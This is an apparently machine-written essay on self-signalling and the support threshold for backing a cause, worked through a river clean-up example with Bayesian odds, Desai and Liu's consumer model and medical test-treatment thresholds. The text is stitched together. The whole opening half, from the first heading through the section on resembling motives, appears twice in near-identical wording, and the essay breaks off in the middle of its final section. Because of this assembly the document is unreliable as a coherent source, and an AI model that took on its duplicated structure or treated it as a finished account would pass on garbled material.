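# Self-signalling and the threshold for supporting a cause

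## What self-signalling is and how it enters a decision to back a cause

Self-signalling is when people choose an act partly for the evidence it gives them about their own character. People are often unsure how generous or committed they are, and they judge partly by what they do. A man may give blood partly because he looks forward to concluding that he is the sort of person who gives blood. Economists and psychologists have used the idea to explain charitable giving, dieting and voting. It also bears on what people endorse. If backing a good cause improves a person's view of herself, she may back a claim about that cause on weaker evidence than she would require if she judged the claim only on its merits.

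Suppose a company announces that it is paying to clean up a polluted river. A woman reads the announcement and decides whether to add her support through an anonymous form, so nobody else will learn what she chose. She cannot inspect the company's accounts, and she is not sure how much she cares about rivers. This example adapts a model of companies' social media posts from Desai and Liu (2025), *Reactive Marketing and the Co-Production of (In)Authenticity*. In the model, a company sends a message in favour of a good cause, and a consumer supports it or ignores it. An outside investigator, called the "checker" here, has time to go through the company's record and reports whether the message looks genuine.

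### Belief, evidence and the threshold

The woman's belief, b, is the probability she gives to the claim being true. It is easiest to follow how evidence moves b by working in odds, b/(1−b), because Bayes' rule (the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence) then becomes a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

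Suppose she thinks that one in five companies of this kind really pays for clean-ups, so her belief is 0.2 and her odds are 1 to 4. Suppose too that companies which pay always announce it, and that half of those that don't pay make the same announcement. The announcement then has a likelihood ratio of 2, which raises her odds to 1 to 2 and her belief to one third. In one of their worked examples, Desai and Liu give the checker a probability p = 0.9 of confirming a true claim and q = 0.3 of confirming a false one. If the checker confirms the claim, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.3 = 3, so her odds rise to 3 to 2 and her belief to 0.6. If the checker fails to confirm it, the ratio is 0.1/0.7, or one seventh, so her odds fall to 1 to 14 and her belief to about 0.07.

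She signs if her belief that the claim is true reaches her support threshold, b*. Desai and Liu assign a loss of 1 to backing a false claim and the same loss to ignoring a true one. With nothing else at stake, she should therefore sign once she thinks the claim is at least as likely to be true as false, so b* is one half. The announcement alone leaves her belief below that threshold, but a confirmation from the checker raises it enough for her to sign.

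Signing may also improve her opinion of herself, whether or not the claim is true. This improvement is the self-image payoff, s, measured in the same units as the mistakes. It lowers her threshold to (1−s)/2. If s is 0.4, the threshold is 0.3, so a belief of one third is enough for her to sign before the checker has said anything.

Her estimate of the company is the same in both cases. She still thinks the claim is more likely false than true, and would say so if asked. In this way self-signalling, at least in this basic form, differs from wishful thinking, which would raise b itself. The two can occur together and can look alike to an observer.

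### A signalling game with one person in it

So far s is just a number. Desai and Liu assume that the consumer gets something out of supporting the message, but they do not derive how much. Explaining where the number comes from requires a signalling game. In the ordinary version, one player knows something about herself, her type, that an observer does not. She acts, the observer infers something about her type from the act, and she cares what the observer infers.

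Bénabou, Falk and Tirole (2026), in *Moral Narratives and Social Norms*, write the payoff from a good deed as

U = (ve − c)a + μv̂(a)

Here a is 1 if the person does the deed and 0 if not, c is what she gives up to do it, and e is the good she expects it to do for others. In the river case, e depends on whether the company is telling the truth. Her type, v, is how much she really cares, and it is either high (v_H) or low (v_L). Before she chooses, the probability that she is the high type is h, so her expected type is v-bar = hv_H + (1−h)v_L. The last term is the image motive, where v̂(a) is the type an observer would expect after seeing her choice and μ is the weight she puts on that opinion.

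In self-signalling the observer is the woman herself, and she can apply Bayes' rule to her own conduct just as she did to the company's. Say she starts at h = 0.5, and reckons that a caring person would sign on evidence like this 80 per cent of the time and an uncaring one 40 per cent of the time. Signing has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises her self-image to two thirds. Not signing has a ratio of 0.2/0.6 and lowers it to one quarter. The gap between those two figures is what signing can earn her. (The 80 and the 40 are placeholders, since in equilibrium they have to match what each type would in fact choose, knowing that the inference is coming.)

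Self-signalling is puzzling because a person must know her type well enough to act on it, but not so well that the act tells her nothing. The literature contains two explanations of how this is possible.

One account relies on memory. In 2006 Bénabou and Tirole, in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, pointed out that people remember what they did much more easily than why they did it, which makes it reasonable to define oneself partly by one's past choices. When the woman decides whether to sign, she feels how much the river matters to her. A year later she can't recall how strong that feeling was, but she remembers signing and can treat that as evidence of how much she cared. The account depends on this forgetting because, as Bénabou and Henkel (2025) spell out in *Identity as Self-Image*, she would learn nothing more from the act if she could recall her original state of mind perfectly.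 They also cite evidence that people remember their good deeds better than their selfish ones. This complicates the account a little, because if she is likely to forget that she ignored the announcement, ignoring it does less harm to her self-image.

The other solution divides the person into two parts at a single moment. In *Self-signaling and self-control*, Prelec and Bodner (2003) suppose that the part that makes choices responds to the person's true disposition, while the conscious mind can only infer that disposition from what she chooses. They add together two kinds of reward. Outcome utility is what she gets from the consequences of the choice, and diagnostic utility is the immediate rise or fall in her self-esteem as she updates her picture of herself.

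Which account is right makes little difference when working out a threshold. Bénabou and Tirole note that the two are formally equivalent if the forgetting can happen very fast. The two accounts do seem to differ in what would weaken the motive. If the problem is memory, a diary entry written on the day, recording exactly how much she cared, ought to blunt self-signalling. But if her conscious mind never had access to the feeling, she could not write that entry.

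Both accounts derive from the psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, which EBSCO's *Self-perception theory (SPT)* traces to 1965. Bem held that people learn about their own attitudes and emotions partly by inferring them from their behaviour and its circumstances. Psychology Fanatic's *Self-Perception Theory* reproduces his 1972 statement that when inner cues are weak or ambiguous, a person is in much the same position as an outside observer. The theory of cognitive dissonance starts from the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, but in Bem's theory people needn't feel any discomfort. They look to their behaviour because they don't know what their attitude is.

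The inference Bem describes is not yet a motive. Self-signalling adds foresight, because someone who expects to infer something about herself from her behaviour has a reason to choose that behaviour with the inference in mind.

### News about oneself, and why anyone wants it

Signing the form changes what the woman believes about how much she cares about rivers, without making her care more, and her payoff depends on that belief. Prelec and Bodner define a self-signalling act as one that a person takes to get good news about her disposition or prospects, even though the act has no effect on either.

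An experiment by George Quattrone and Amos Tversky illustrates self-signalling. Subjects held a hand in cold water for as long as they could bear, and were then told that their tolerance after exercise would reveal whether they had an inborn heart condition. Half were told that a bad heart raises tolerance, and half that it lowers it. After a minute on a treadmill they tried again, and the vast majority shifted in the direction they had been told meant a healthy heart. Changing how long they kept a hand in the water could not change the condition of their hearts, and most did not realise they had tried to bias the result.

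Prelec and Bodner argue that a person can learn something about herself from an action even if she took it to think better of herself. A clear-sighted person will discount for that motive, as she would when judging anyone else. She won't take a 25-cent donation as proof of altruism, because even someone indifferent to the poor would give a quarter to feel good about having given. But an action still carries some information as long as people who care are more likely to take it than people who don't. Prelec and Bodner also consider a person who doesn't discount at all and so ends up with too high an opinion of herself. They suspect that she may be closer to real life.

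Bénabou and Henkel give four reasons why people value beliefs about themselves. The simplest is that it is pleasant to think of oneself as a caring person. They remark that even people about to die, who have no future in which to benefit from their self-image and dignity, care about them. The second reason is that such beliefs let people anticipate future enjoyment. If the woman has joined a river trust and made friends there, believing that she cares about rivers lets her look forward to years of enjoying it, and the more she has already put in, the more that belief matters to her. Third, people with imperfect willpower persevere longer at work they believe they are committed to. Finally, it is easier to persuade others of one's good qualities if one believes in them.

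Prelec and Bodner mention another motive, which they call magical and then set aside. A voter may vote because doing so suggests that people like her will vote too. The woman could sign for the same reason, treating her signature as evidence of how many others are signing.

The formula combines all of these into the single weight μ. That is convenient and usually harmless, but it assumes that each unit of improvement in self-image is worth the same as the last. Someone who already thinks well of herself and dreads finding out otherwise doesn't fit that assumption, and she may prefer not to test herself.

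### Three motives that resemble it

Social image is the motive most similar to self-signalling. Bénabou and colleagues use the same equation for both and change only who the observer is. In the social case, the person knows her own type and her friends or employers don't. Making the choice private removes the social motive but leaves the self-signalling one. The social motive is plainly strong outside the laboratory, since Bénabou and Tirole cite studies in which anonymous gifts typically make up less than 1 per cent of donations. The river decision takes place on an anonymous form because, if the woman's friends could see her choice, a low threshold would be weak evidence of what she wanted to believe about herself.

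Self-signalling is harder to distinguish from warm glow, the economists' term for the pleasure of giving as such. Bénabou and Tirole argue that the term covers both a fixed taste for giving and the satisfaction people take in what their giving shows about them. This satisfaction depends on circumstances. Suppose the company offers a shopping voucher to everyone who signs. The voucher would not change a fixed taste for signing, but it would reduce the self-image benefit, because next year the woman won't be sure whether she signed for the river or for the voucher.

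Bénabou and Tirole find this pattern in a study of blood donation by Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson. Among women, 52 per cent were willing to join a donor programme unpaid, 30 per cent when offered about $7, and 53 per cent when they could pass the money to a charity. A fixed taste for giving blood would not produce the drop when payment was offered, though the women may have cared how they looked to others as well as to themselves.

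Desai and Liu group self-signalling with a wish to support good causes whether or not the message is authentic, because the two are observationally equivalent. Within their model they are right, since expressive payoffs (rewards for endorsing a claim that don't depend on whether the claim is true) of equal size lower the threshold by the same amount. The difference starts to matter when something changes what the act of support reveals.

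In the economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton's model of group identity, members absorb a group's norms and suffer when they break one. If the woman belongs to an angling club whose members stand up for rivers, ignoring the announcement may make her feel disloyal, even if she knows exactly how much she cares. Self-signalling doesn't work on someone who knows herself that well. Bénabou and Henkel describe the difference as choosing one's preferences versus choosing one's beliefs, but then make the distinction less sharp, which I think is right as far as the evidence goes.

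## What self-signalling is and how it enters a decision to back a cause

Self-signalling is choosing an act partly as evidence to oneself of one's own character. People are often unsure how generous or committed they are, and they judge partly by what they do. A man who gives blood can conclude that he is the sort of person who gives blood, and he may go partly so that he can draw that conclusion. Economists and psychologists have used the idea to explain charitable giving, dieting and voting. It also applies to endorsements. If backing a good cause improves a person's view of herself, she may back a claim about that cause on weaker evidence than the claim requires.

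A company announces that it is paying to clean up a polluted river. A woman reads the announcement and decides whether to add her support through an anonymous form, so nobody will learn what she chose. She cannot inspect the company's accounts, and she is not sure how much she cares about rivers. This example adapts a model of companies' social media posts from *Reactive Marketing and the Co-Production of (In)Authenticity* (Desai and Liu, 2025). In the model, a company sends a message in favour of a good cause, a consumer supports it or ignores it, and an outside investigator (the "checker") goes through the company's record and reports whether the message looks genuine.

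### Belief, evidence and the threshold

The woman's belief, b, is the probability she gives to the claim being true. It is easiest to follow how evidence moves b by working in odds, b/(1−b), because Bayes' rule (the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence) then becomes a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

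Suppose she thinks that one company in five of this kind pays for clean-ups, so her belief is 0.2 and her odds are 1 to 4. Suppose also that companies which pay always announce it, while half of those that don't pay claim that they do. The announcement then has a likelihood ratio of 2, which raises her odds to 1 to 2 and her belief to one third. In one of their worked examples, Desai and Liu give the checker a probability p = 0.9 of confirming a true claim and q = 0.3 of confirming a false one. If the checker then confirms the company's claim, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.3 = 3, so her odds rise to 3 to 2 and her belief to 0.6. If the checker fails to confirm it, the ratio is 0.1/0.7, or one seventh, so her odds fall to 1 to 14 and her belief to about 0.07.

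She signs if she thinks the claim is likely enough to be true to meet her support threshold, b*. Desai and Liu assign a loss of 1 both to backing a false claim and to ignoring a true one. With nothing else at stake, she should therefore sign when she thinks the claim is at least as likely to be true as false, which makes b* one half. The announcement alone doesn't raise her belief to that threshold, but a confirmation from the checker does.

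Signing may also improve her opinion of herself, whether or not the claim is true. This self-image payoff, s, is measured in the same units as the losses from her mistakes, and it lowers her threshold to (1−s)/2. If s is 0.4, the threshold is 0.3, so she signs before the checker has reported even if she thinks the claim has only a one-in-three chance of being true.

Her estimate of the company is the same in both cases. She still thinks the claim is probably false and would admit it if asked. Self-signalling, at least in this basic form, therefore differs from wishful thinking, which would raise b itself. The two can occur together, and they can look alike to an observer.

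### A signalling game with one person in it

Desai and Liu assume that the consumer gets some benefit, s, from supporting the message, but they do not derive its size. Deriving it requires a signalling game. In the ordinary version, one player knows something about herself, her type, that an observer does not. She acts, the observer infers her type from the act, and she cares what the observer concludes.

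Bénabou, Falk and Tirole (2026), in *Moral Narratives and Social Norms*, write the payoff from a good deed as

U = (ve − c)a + μv̂(a)

Here a is 1 if the person does the deed and 0 if not, c is what she gives up to do it, and e is the good she expects it to do for others. In the river case, e depends on whether the company is telling the truth. Her type, v, is how much she really cares, and it is either high (v_H) or low (v_L). Before she chooses, the probability that she is the high type is h, so her expected type is v-bar = hv_H + (1−h)v_L. The last term represents the image motive, where v̂(a) is the type an observer would expect after seeing what she does, and μ is the weight she puts on that opinion.

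In self-signalling the observer is the woman herself, and she can apply Bayes' rule to her own conduct just as she did to the company's. Say she starts at h = 0.5, and reckons that a caring person would sign on evidence like this 80 per cent of the time and an uncaring one 40 per cent of the time. Signing has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises her self-image to two thirds. Not signing has a ratio of 0.2/0.6 and lowers it to one quarter. The wider the gap between those two figures, the more signing is worth to her. (The 80 and the 40 are placeholders, since in equilibrium they have to match what each type would in fact choose, knowing that the inference is coming.)

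She has to know her type well enough to act on it, but not so well that she learns nothing from the act. The literature offers two ways to resolve this tension.

One account relies on memory. In *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006), Bénabou and Tirole pointed out that people remember what they did much more easily than why they did it, which makes it reasonable to define oneself partly by one's past choices. When the woman decides whether to sign, she feels how much the river matters to her. A year later she remembers signing but not how strongly she felt, so by signing she leaves her later self evidence of how much she cared. The account depends on this forgetting. In *Identity as Self-Image* (2025), Bénabou and Henkel explain that if she could later recall her original state of mind perfectly, she would learn nothing more from having signed. They also cite evidence that people remember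 their good deeds better than their selfish ones. This complicates the account a little, because if she is likely to forget having ignored the announcement, ignoring it does less harm to her self-image.

The other solution divides the person at a single moment. In *Self-signaling and self-control*, Prelec and Bodner (2003) suppose that the part of us that makes choices responds to our true disposition, while the conscious mind can only infer that disposition from what we choose. The total reward from a choice is the sum of outcome utility and diagnostic utility. Outcome utility is what the person gets from the consequences of the choice. Diagnostic utility is the immediate rise or fall in her self-esteem when she updates her picture of herself.

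Which account is right makes little difference to working out a threshold. Bénabou and Tirole note that the two are formally equivalent if the forgetting can happen very fast. But they seem to differ on what would weaken the motive. A diary entry written on the day, recording exactly how much she cared, should weaken self-signalling if the problem is memory, but not if her conscious mind never had access to the feeling, because she would have nothing to write down.

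Both accounts derive from the psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, which EBSCO's *Self-perception theory (SPT)* traces to 1965. Bem held that people learn about their own attitudes and emotions partly by inferring them from their behaviour and its circumstances. When inner cues are weak or ambiguous, he wrote in 1972, a person is in much the same position as an outside observer (quoted in Psychology Fanatic's *Self-Perception Theory*). The theory of cognitive dissonance, by contrast, starts from the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. In Bem's theory, people needn't feel any discomfort; they look to their behaviour because they are unsure of their own attitudes.

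Bem describes an inference, though, which does not by itself give a person a motive. Self-signalling adds foresight. Someone who expects to draw conclusions about herself from her behaviour has a reason to choose that behaviour with those conclusions in mind.

### News about oneself, and why anyone wants it

Signing the form changes how much the woman believes she cares about rivers without making her care more, and the payoff comes from that belief. Prelec and Bodner define a self-signalling act as one that a person takes to get good news about her disposition or prospects, even when the act has no effect on either.

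They single out an experiment by George Quattrone and Amos Tversky as an especially elegant case. Subjects held a hand in cold water for as long as they could bear, and then heard that their tolerance after exercise would reveal whether they had an inborn heart condition. The experimenters told half of them that a bad heart raises tolerance and the other half that it lowers it. When the subjects repeated the test after a minute on a treadmill, the vast majority changed their tolerance in the direction they had been told indicated a healthy heart. This change could not affect the condition of their hearts, and most of the subjects were unaware of having tried to bias the result.

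Prelec and Bodner argue that an action can tell a person something about herself even if she took it in order to think well of herself. A clear-sighted person will discount for that motive, as she would with anyone else. She won't take a 25-cent donation as proof of altruism, because even someone indifferent to the poor would give a quarter to feel generous. But an action still carries some information as long as people who care are more likely to take it than people who don't. Prelec and Bodner also consider a person who doesn't discount at all and so ends up with too high an opinion of herself. They suspect that she may be closer to real life.

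Bénabou and Henkel give four reasons why a belief about oneself can be valuable. First, it is pleasant to think of oneself as a caring person. They remark that even people about to die care about their self-image and dignity, when they have little future left in which these could be useful. Second, if a woman has joined a river trust and made friends there, believing that she cares about rivers lets her look forward to years of enjoying her membership, and the more she has already put in, the more that belief is worth to her. Third, people with imperfect willpower persevere longer at work they believe they are committed to. Fourth, people can more easily persuade others of their good qualities if they believe in those qualities themselves.

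Prelec and Bodner also mention, but set aside, a motive they call magical. A voter may turn out because doing so suggests that people like her will turn out too. The woman could likewise sign because she treats her own signature as evidence of how many others are signing.

The formula combines all of these into the single weight μ, which is convenient but assumes that each unit of improvement in self-image is worth the same as the last. That assumption doesn't fit someone who already thinks well of herself and dreads finding out otherwise. She may prefer not to test herself.

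### Motives that resemble it

Social image is the concept closest to self-signalling. Bénabou and colleagues use the same equation for both and change only who is observing. In the social case, the person knows her own type and her friends or employers don't. The practical difference is that privacy removes the social motive but not the private one. The social motive is clearly strong outside the laboratory. Bénabou and Tirole cite studies in which anonymous gifts typically make up less than 1 per cent of donations. The river decision takes place on an anonymous form because, if the woman's friends could see her choice, a low threshold would reveal little about what she wanted to believe about herself.

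Self-signalling is harder to distinguish from a warm glow, the economists' term for the pleasure of giving itself. Bénabou and Tirole argue that the term covers both a fixed taste for giving, which some people have, and the satisfaction people take in what a gift reveals about them, which depends on circumstances. Suppose the company offers a shopping voucher to everyone who signs. The voucher wouldn't change a fixed taste for signing, but it would weaken the boost to the woman's self-image, because next year she wouldn't be sure whether she had signed for the river or for the voucher.

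Bénabou and Tirole find this pattern in a study of blood donation by Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson. Among women, 52 per cent were willing to join a donor programme unpaid, 30 per cent when offered about $7, and 53 per cent when they could give the money to charity. A fixed taste for giving blood would not explain the drop when payment was offered, though the women may have cared how they looked to others as well as to themselves.

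Desai and Liu group self-signalling with a wish to support good causes whether or not the message is authentic, and remark that the two are observationally equivalent. Within their model they are right, since expressive payoffs (rewards for endorsing a claim that do not depend on its truth) of the same size lower the threshold by the same amount. The difference matters when something changes what the act reveals about the person doing it.

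Group identity, as the economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton model it, works through membership. Members absorb the group's norms and suffer when they break one. If the woman belongs to an angling club whose members stand up for rivers, ignoring the announcement may make her feel disloyal, even if she knows exactly how much she cares. Self-signalling does not affect someone who knows herself that well. Bénabou and Henkel describe the contrast, in simplified terms, as one between choosing one's preferences and choosing one's beliefs. They add that real cases mix the two, because people are often unsure how attached they are to a group, and the least secure members, such as recent converts, often affirm their membership most zealously. A new member of the angling club might sign to convince herself that she belongs.

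### The order of work

A model of a decision to back a cause has to be built in a certain order. The modeller starts with what the person loses by backing a false claim and by ignoring a true one, which sets the threshold she would use if her self-image were not involved. Next comes the self-image payoff, which depends on what each choice would reveal about her and how much she minds, and the modeller compares its size with the loss from a mistake. The modeller then adds the evidence, meaning her starting belief, the checker's p and q, and whether she can avoid looking. Other players follow because they respond to all of this. Desai and Liu solve for the consumer's threshold before they turn to the company, since a company that knows how little evidence its supporters need can decide how often to make unjustified claims. Measurement comes last because a low threshold in the data could come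 from self-image, a warm glow or optimism about the company, and the modeller needs the rest of the model to know which observations would distinguish these explanations.

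## Calculating the support threshold when the self-image payoff is fixed

The threshold of (1−s)/2 comes from comparing what the woman can expect if she signs with what she can expect if she ignores the announcement. Desai and Liu write her payoff, in the notation used here, as

U = s·a − (a − θ)²

Here a is 1 if she signs and 0 if she doesn't, and θ is 1 if the company really is paying for the clean-up and 0 if it isn't. Since a and θ can only be 0 or 1, the squared term is just a loss of 1 whenever her choice doesn't match the truth. If she signs, she gets s for certain and loses 1 with probability 1 − b. If she doesn't sign, she loses 1 with probability b. So she signs when

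s − (1 − b) ≥ −b

which rearranges to b ≥ (1−s)/2. Desai and Liu keep s between 0 and 1. When s is 1 the threshold is zero, so that she would sign even a claim she knew to be false.

The payoff s is how she feels about herself after signing minus how she feels after not signing. So s is also positive for a woman who would take no pride in signing but would be ashamed of ignoring the river.

A fixed s also means that she keeps it even if the company turns out to be lying. If only signing a true claim improved her opinion of herself, she would expect to receive s with probability b, and her threshold would be 1/(2+s). With s at 0.4, that is about 0.42, compared with 0.3 for a fixed payoff. The fixed version seems reasonable for an anonymous signature that she never checks up on, but less so if she expects to read about the company in the news next month.

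### Unequal losses and a cost of signing

Desai and Liu's two mistakes cost the same, and signing is free. To relax this, let F be the loss from backing a false claim, M the loss from not backing a true one, and c the cost of backing, such as the time it takes to fill in the form. Signing now brings her s − c − F(1−b), and not signing brings −Mb. She signs when her belief is at least

b* = (F + c − s)/(F + M)

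Without s and c, this is F/(F+M), a standard result in decision theory. *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026) derives it for a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient who may be ill. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write it as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who is ill and H is the net harm of treating someone who isn't. Their B is the same quantity as M, because missing a benefit affects the comparison as much as suffering a loss of the same size.

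The self-image payoff lowers the threshold by s/(F+M), so a given payoff matters less when more is at stake. Less is at stake if her signature is unlikely to affect anything. The unpleasantness of filling in the form, c, offsets s unit for unit, so if the two are equal, she behaves as though neither existed.

Choosing values for F and M is harder. Setting them equal assumes that she would mind ignoring a real clean-up as much as endorsing a sham. There is some reason to think that people mind the sham more. *Inauthenticity aversion* (Silver, Newman and Small, 2021) argues that consumers treat inauthenticity as a moral transgression and respond with outrage and contempt, which is much stronger than missing the pleasure of something authentic. If F is 1 and M is only 0.5, her threshold without any self-image payoff is two thirds, and a payoff of 0.4 lowers it to 0.4. Her belief of one third,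 which was enough for her to sign when the losses were equal, is no longer enough.

Doctors may have a similar asymmetry. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) compares the probability of tuberculosis at which treatment is calculated to be worthwhile, around 2 to 3 per cent, with the probability at which doctors say they would start treating, 20 to 50 per cent. One of its explanations is that doctors mind the harm they cause by treating more than the harm they allow by not treating. The evidence for this is mixed. Adding cost and regret to the calculation raised the threshold from 2.8 to 11.9 per cent in a study of 28 health professionals in Rwanda, but lowered it from 2.9 to 2.0 per cent in a study of 242 in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh.

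The losses can also be unequal in the other direction. If M is 2 and F is 1, the threshold without a self-image payoff is one third, which is exactly the woman's belief after the announcement, so she would sign whether or not it improved her opinion of herself. Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, use the example of a walker who sees something long, dark and thin on a forest path. Treating a snake as a stick is much worse than treating a stick as a snake, so she should tread carefully even if she thinks it is probably a stick. They find that the first small asymmetry has the largest effect on behaviour. In the formula, raising M from 1 to 2 lowers the threshold by 17 percentage points, while raising it from 2 to 3 lowers it by only 8 more. A modest difference in how much someone minds the two mistakes can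 therefore look just like a self-image payoff of one third, which I think is the main weakness of the equal-loss version for interpreting behaviour.

The payoff that Bénabou and colleagues use, (ve − c)a plus the image term, amounts to yet another choice of stakes. Let e be the probability that the claim is true. Then backing a true claim is worth v to her and backing a false one costs her only c. In the general formula, F is 0 and M is v, so

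b* = (c − s)/v

This fits a donor who would regret the wasted money but would not feel she had done wrong by trusting a dishonest charity. It fits a free signature badly, because when c is zero the threshold is zero or below, and a person would sign everything she was asked to sign. If people hesitate over a form that costs them nothing, they must mind endorsing something false, which is what F represents.

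With these stakes her type also enters the threshold directly. Suppose c is 0.3 and s is 0.1. A woman with v = 1 has a threshold of 0.3 without the self-image payoff and 0.2 with it. For a woman with v = 0.5, who cares half as much, the two figures are 0.6 and 0.4. The same payoff moves the less caring woman's threshold twice as far, because she has less at stake in the river. (For Bénabou and colleagues s isn't a fixed number either, since what an act reveals depends on what each type would have done.)

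### What the payoff is worth in evidence

Going back to equal losses and free signing, the threshold can also be written in odds. A belief of (1−s)/2 corresponds to odds of (1−s)/(1+s), so the woman signs when her odds are at least 1/K, where

K = (1+s)/(1−s)

Without a self-image payoff, she would need even odds, or odds of 1, to support the cause. The payoff therefore has the same effect on her behaviour as favourable evidence with a likelihood ratio of K, so K can be called the payoff's evidence equivalent.

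| Self-image payoff s | Threshold b* | Threshold in odds | Evidence equivalent K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 1.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 to 3 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 1 to 9 | 9 |

The checker's confirmation has a likelihood ratio of 3. A self-image payoff of 0.5 affects her decision as much as one confirmation, and a payoff of 0.8 as much as two independent confirmations. A payoff of 0.1 has much less effect than one confirmation.

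K grows faster as the payoff s rises. This is easy to miss from the threshold alone, which falls by 5 percentage points for every 0.1 increase in s. Raising s from 0 to 0.1 increases K only from 1 to 1.22, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 increases K from 9 to 19.

If the losses are unequal and signing is still free, K becomes (1 + s/M)/(1 − s/F). A payoff of 0.4 has an evidence equivalent of 2.3 when both losses are 1. This rises to 3 if the woman minds a missed clean-up half as much as a sham, and falls to 2 if she minds it twice as much. The evidence equivalent therefore depends on the losses as well as the payoff, so a value calculated for one decision shouldn't be applied to another with different losses.

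### When refusing is the flattering choice

Some people would think better of themselves for not signing. If the woman prides herself on seeing through corporate publicity, she gets the payoff s from ignoring the announcement. This changes the sign of s in the comparison, so her threshold rises to (1+s)/2, and the minimum odds she needs rise from 1/K to K. If s is 0.4, her threshold is 0.7. The checker's confirmation raises her belief only to 0.6, so she still refuses, even though she now thinks the company is probably telling the truth.

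*Moral Inversion* (Gradwohl, Hillman and Spruk, 2026) derives the same threshold in a different setting. In its model, people choose which of two accounts of a harm to endorse. They gain 1 for endorsing the correct account, and one of the accounts also carries a fixed expressive payoff, s. A person endorses the account without the expressive payoff only if she gives it a probability of at least (1+s)/2. If she gives it a probability between one half and that threshold, she endorses the other account, even though she thinks it is less likely to be correct. The paper's historical example is the Dreyfus affair, in which a French court condemned an innocent officer while the real spy went free to public applause.

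The woman may well take pride both in being someone who stands up for rivers and in being someone nobody can fool. Only the difference between the two enters her threshold. If they cancel, her threshold is exactly one half, but she may still care about how her choice affects her self-image.

### What a checker's report can change

Now suppose the woman waits for the checker's report before deciding. Her odds before it arrives, including whatever she learned from the announcement, are b/(1−b). A confirmation multiplies them by p/q, and a negative report multiplies them by (1−p)/(1−q). She compares the result with 1/K, which divides her possible starting beliefs into three zones.

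- She backs the claim whatever the checker reports if her odds would still be high enough after a negative report. That requires starting odds of at least (1/K) × (1−q)/(1−p).
- She refuses whatever the checker reports if even a confirmation would leave her odds too low, which happens when they start below (1/K) × q/p.
- Anywhere in between, she follows the checker.

Written as beliefs, the upper cutoff is

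(1−s)(1−q) / [(1−s)(1−q) + (1+s)(1−p)]

and the lower one is

(1−s)q / [(1−s)q + (1+s)p]

Desai and Liu derive the upper cutoff and call the zone above it "automatic affirmation". A company that knows its supporters are in this zone has no reason to hold back a false claim. A reader who checks the lower cutoff against their appendix will find 1−p printed where q should be, in both the numerator and the matching term of the denominator. With p = 0.9, q = 0.3 and s = 0.1, the correct cutoff is 0.21, but the printed formula gives 0.08.

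Doctors have used the same three zones for decades. The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out when a test is worth doing, and de Rooij and colleagues set out the pair's formulas. Below the "test threshold", treatment would not be justified even after a positive result, and above the "test-treatment threshold", it would be justified even after a negative one. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* illustrates the upper zone with a patient in Uganda who is so likely to have tuberculosis that he would still be above the treatment threshold after a negative test, so the recommendation is to treat him without testing. Pauker and Kassirer's formulas become the general version of the woman's cutoffs if F + c − s replaces the harm of treating a healthy patient and M − c + s replaces the benefit of treating an ill one.

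In the running example, a confirmation raises the woman's belief to 0.6 and a negative report lowers it to about 0.07. She therefore follows the checker when s is 0.4, as she would with no self-image payoff. The payoff of 0.4 determined her choice before the report arrived, but it makes no difference once she waits for the report. She would sign after a negative report only if s were at least 0.87.

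The table gives the cutoffs for two checkers that both wrongly confirm 30 per cent of false claims. One confirms 60 per cent of true claims and the other 90 per cent.

| s | p | Refuses whatever the report if belief starts below | Backs whatever the report if belief starts at or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

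Self-signalling makes some people ignore a checker and others start to follow it. When the checker has p = 0.9, a woman whose initial belief is 0.8 follows it if she has no self-image payoff, but signs whatever it reports if her payoff is 0.5. A more sceptical woman, who starts at 0.2, refuses without a payoff even after a confirmation, which raises her belief only to 0.43. With a payoff of 0.5, that belief is more than enough for her to sign, so she follows the checker.

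This is because s multiplies the odds at both cutoffs by the same factor. Whatever s is, the odds at the upper cutoff are 21 times those at the lower one for this checker and 3.5 times for the less accurate one. The tuberculosis figures show the same pattern. De Rooij and colleagues report thresholds for hospital patients with HIV, calculated from doctors' decisions about hypothetical cases. For stable patients the treatment threshold was 79.6 per cent, with testing worthwhile between 8.2 and 97 per cent. For unstable patients, who have more to lose from a missed diagnosis, it was 3.4 per cent, with testing worthwhile between 0.08 and 23 per cent. The change in stakes moved the range but not its width in odds, which depends on the accuracy of the test. In both cases the odds at the treatment threshold are about 44 times those at the lower limit, and the odds at the upper limit are about 8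 times those at the treatment threshold.

Someone who backs the cause whatever the checker reports may still take the checker seriously, since the self-image payoff s doesn't affect her belief. An observer who saw her sign after a negative report might easily conclude that she didn't believe the report.

Desai and Liu's survey of 201 social media users gives a rough idea of how many people might be in the outer zones. Asked how much a fact-checker's dispute would reduce their likelihood of engaging with a company's pro-social message, 12 per cent answered "not at all". People in the always-back zone should give that answer, but so should people who never engage with such messages. About 70 per cent agreed that they would support a message without knowing whether it was genuine if they strongly believed in the cause. This fits a low threshold, though people who don't know whether a message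 is genuine may still think it probably is. Both figures also come from people's predictions about themselves, which I wouldn't rely on heavily in a study of self-image.

### Whether a more accurate checker has less influence

Desai and Liu write that as the investigator's signal becomes more accurate, "it exerts less influence on the decision ...", because people with a strong self-image motive use it to validate a choice they were already inclined to make. But their formula implies that a more accurate signal has more influence on a supporter who simply accepts the report as given.

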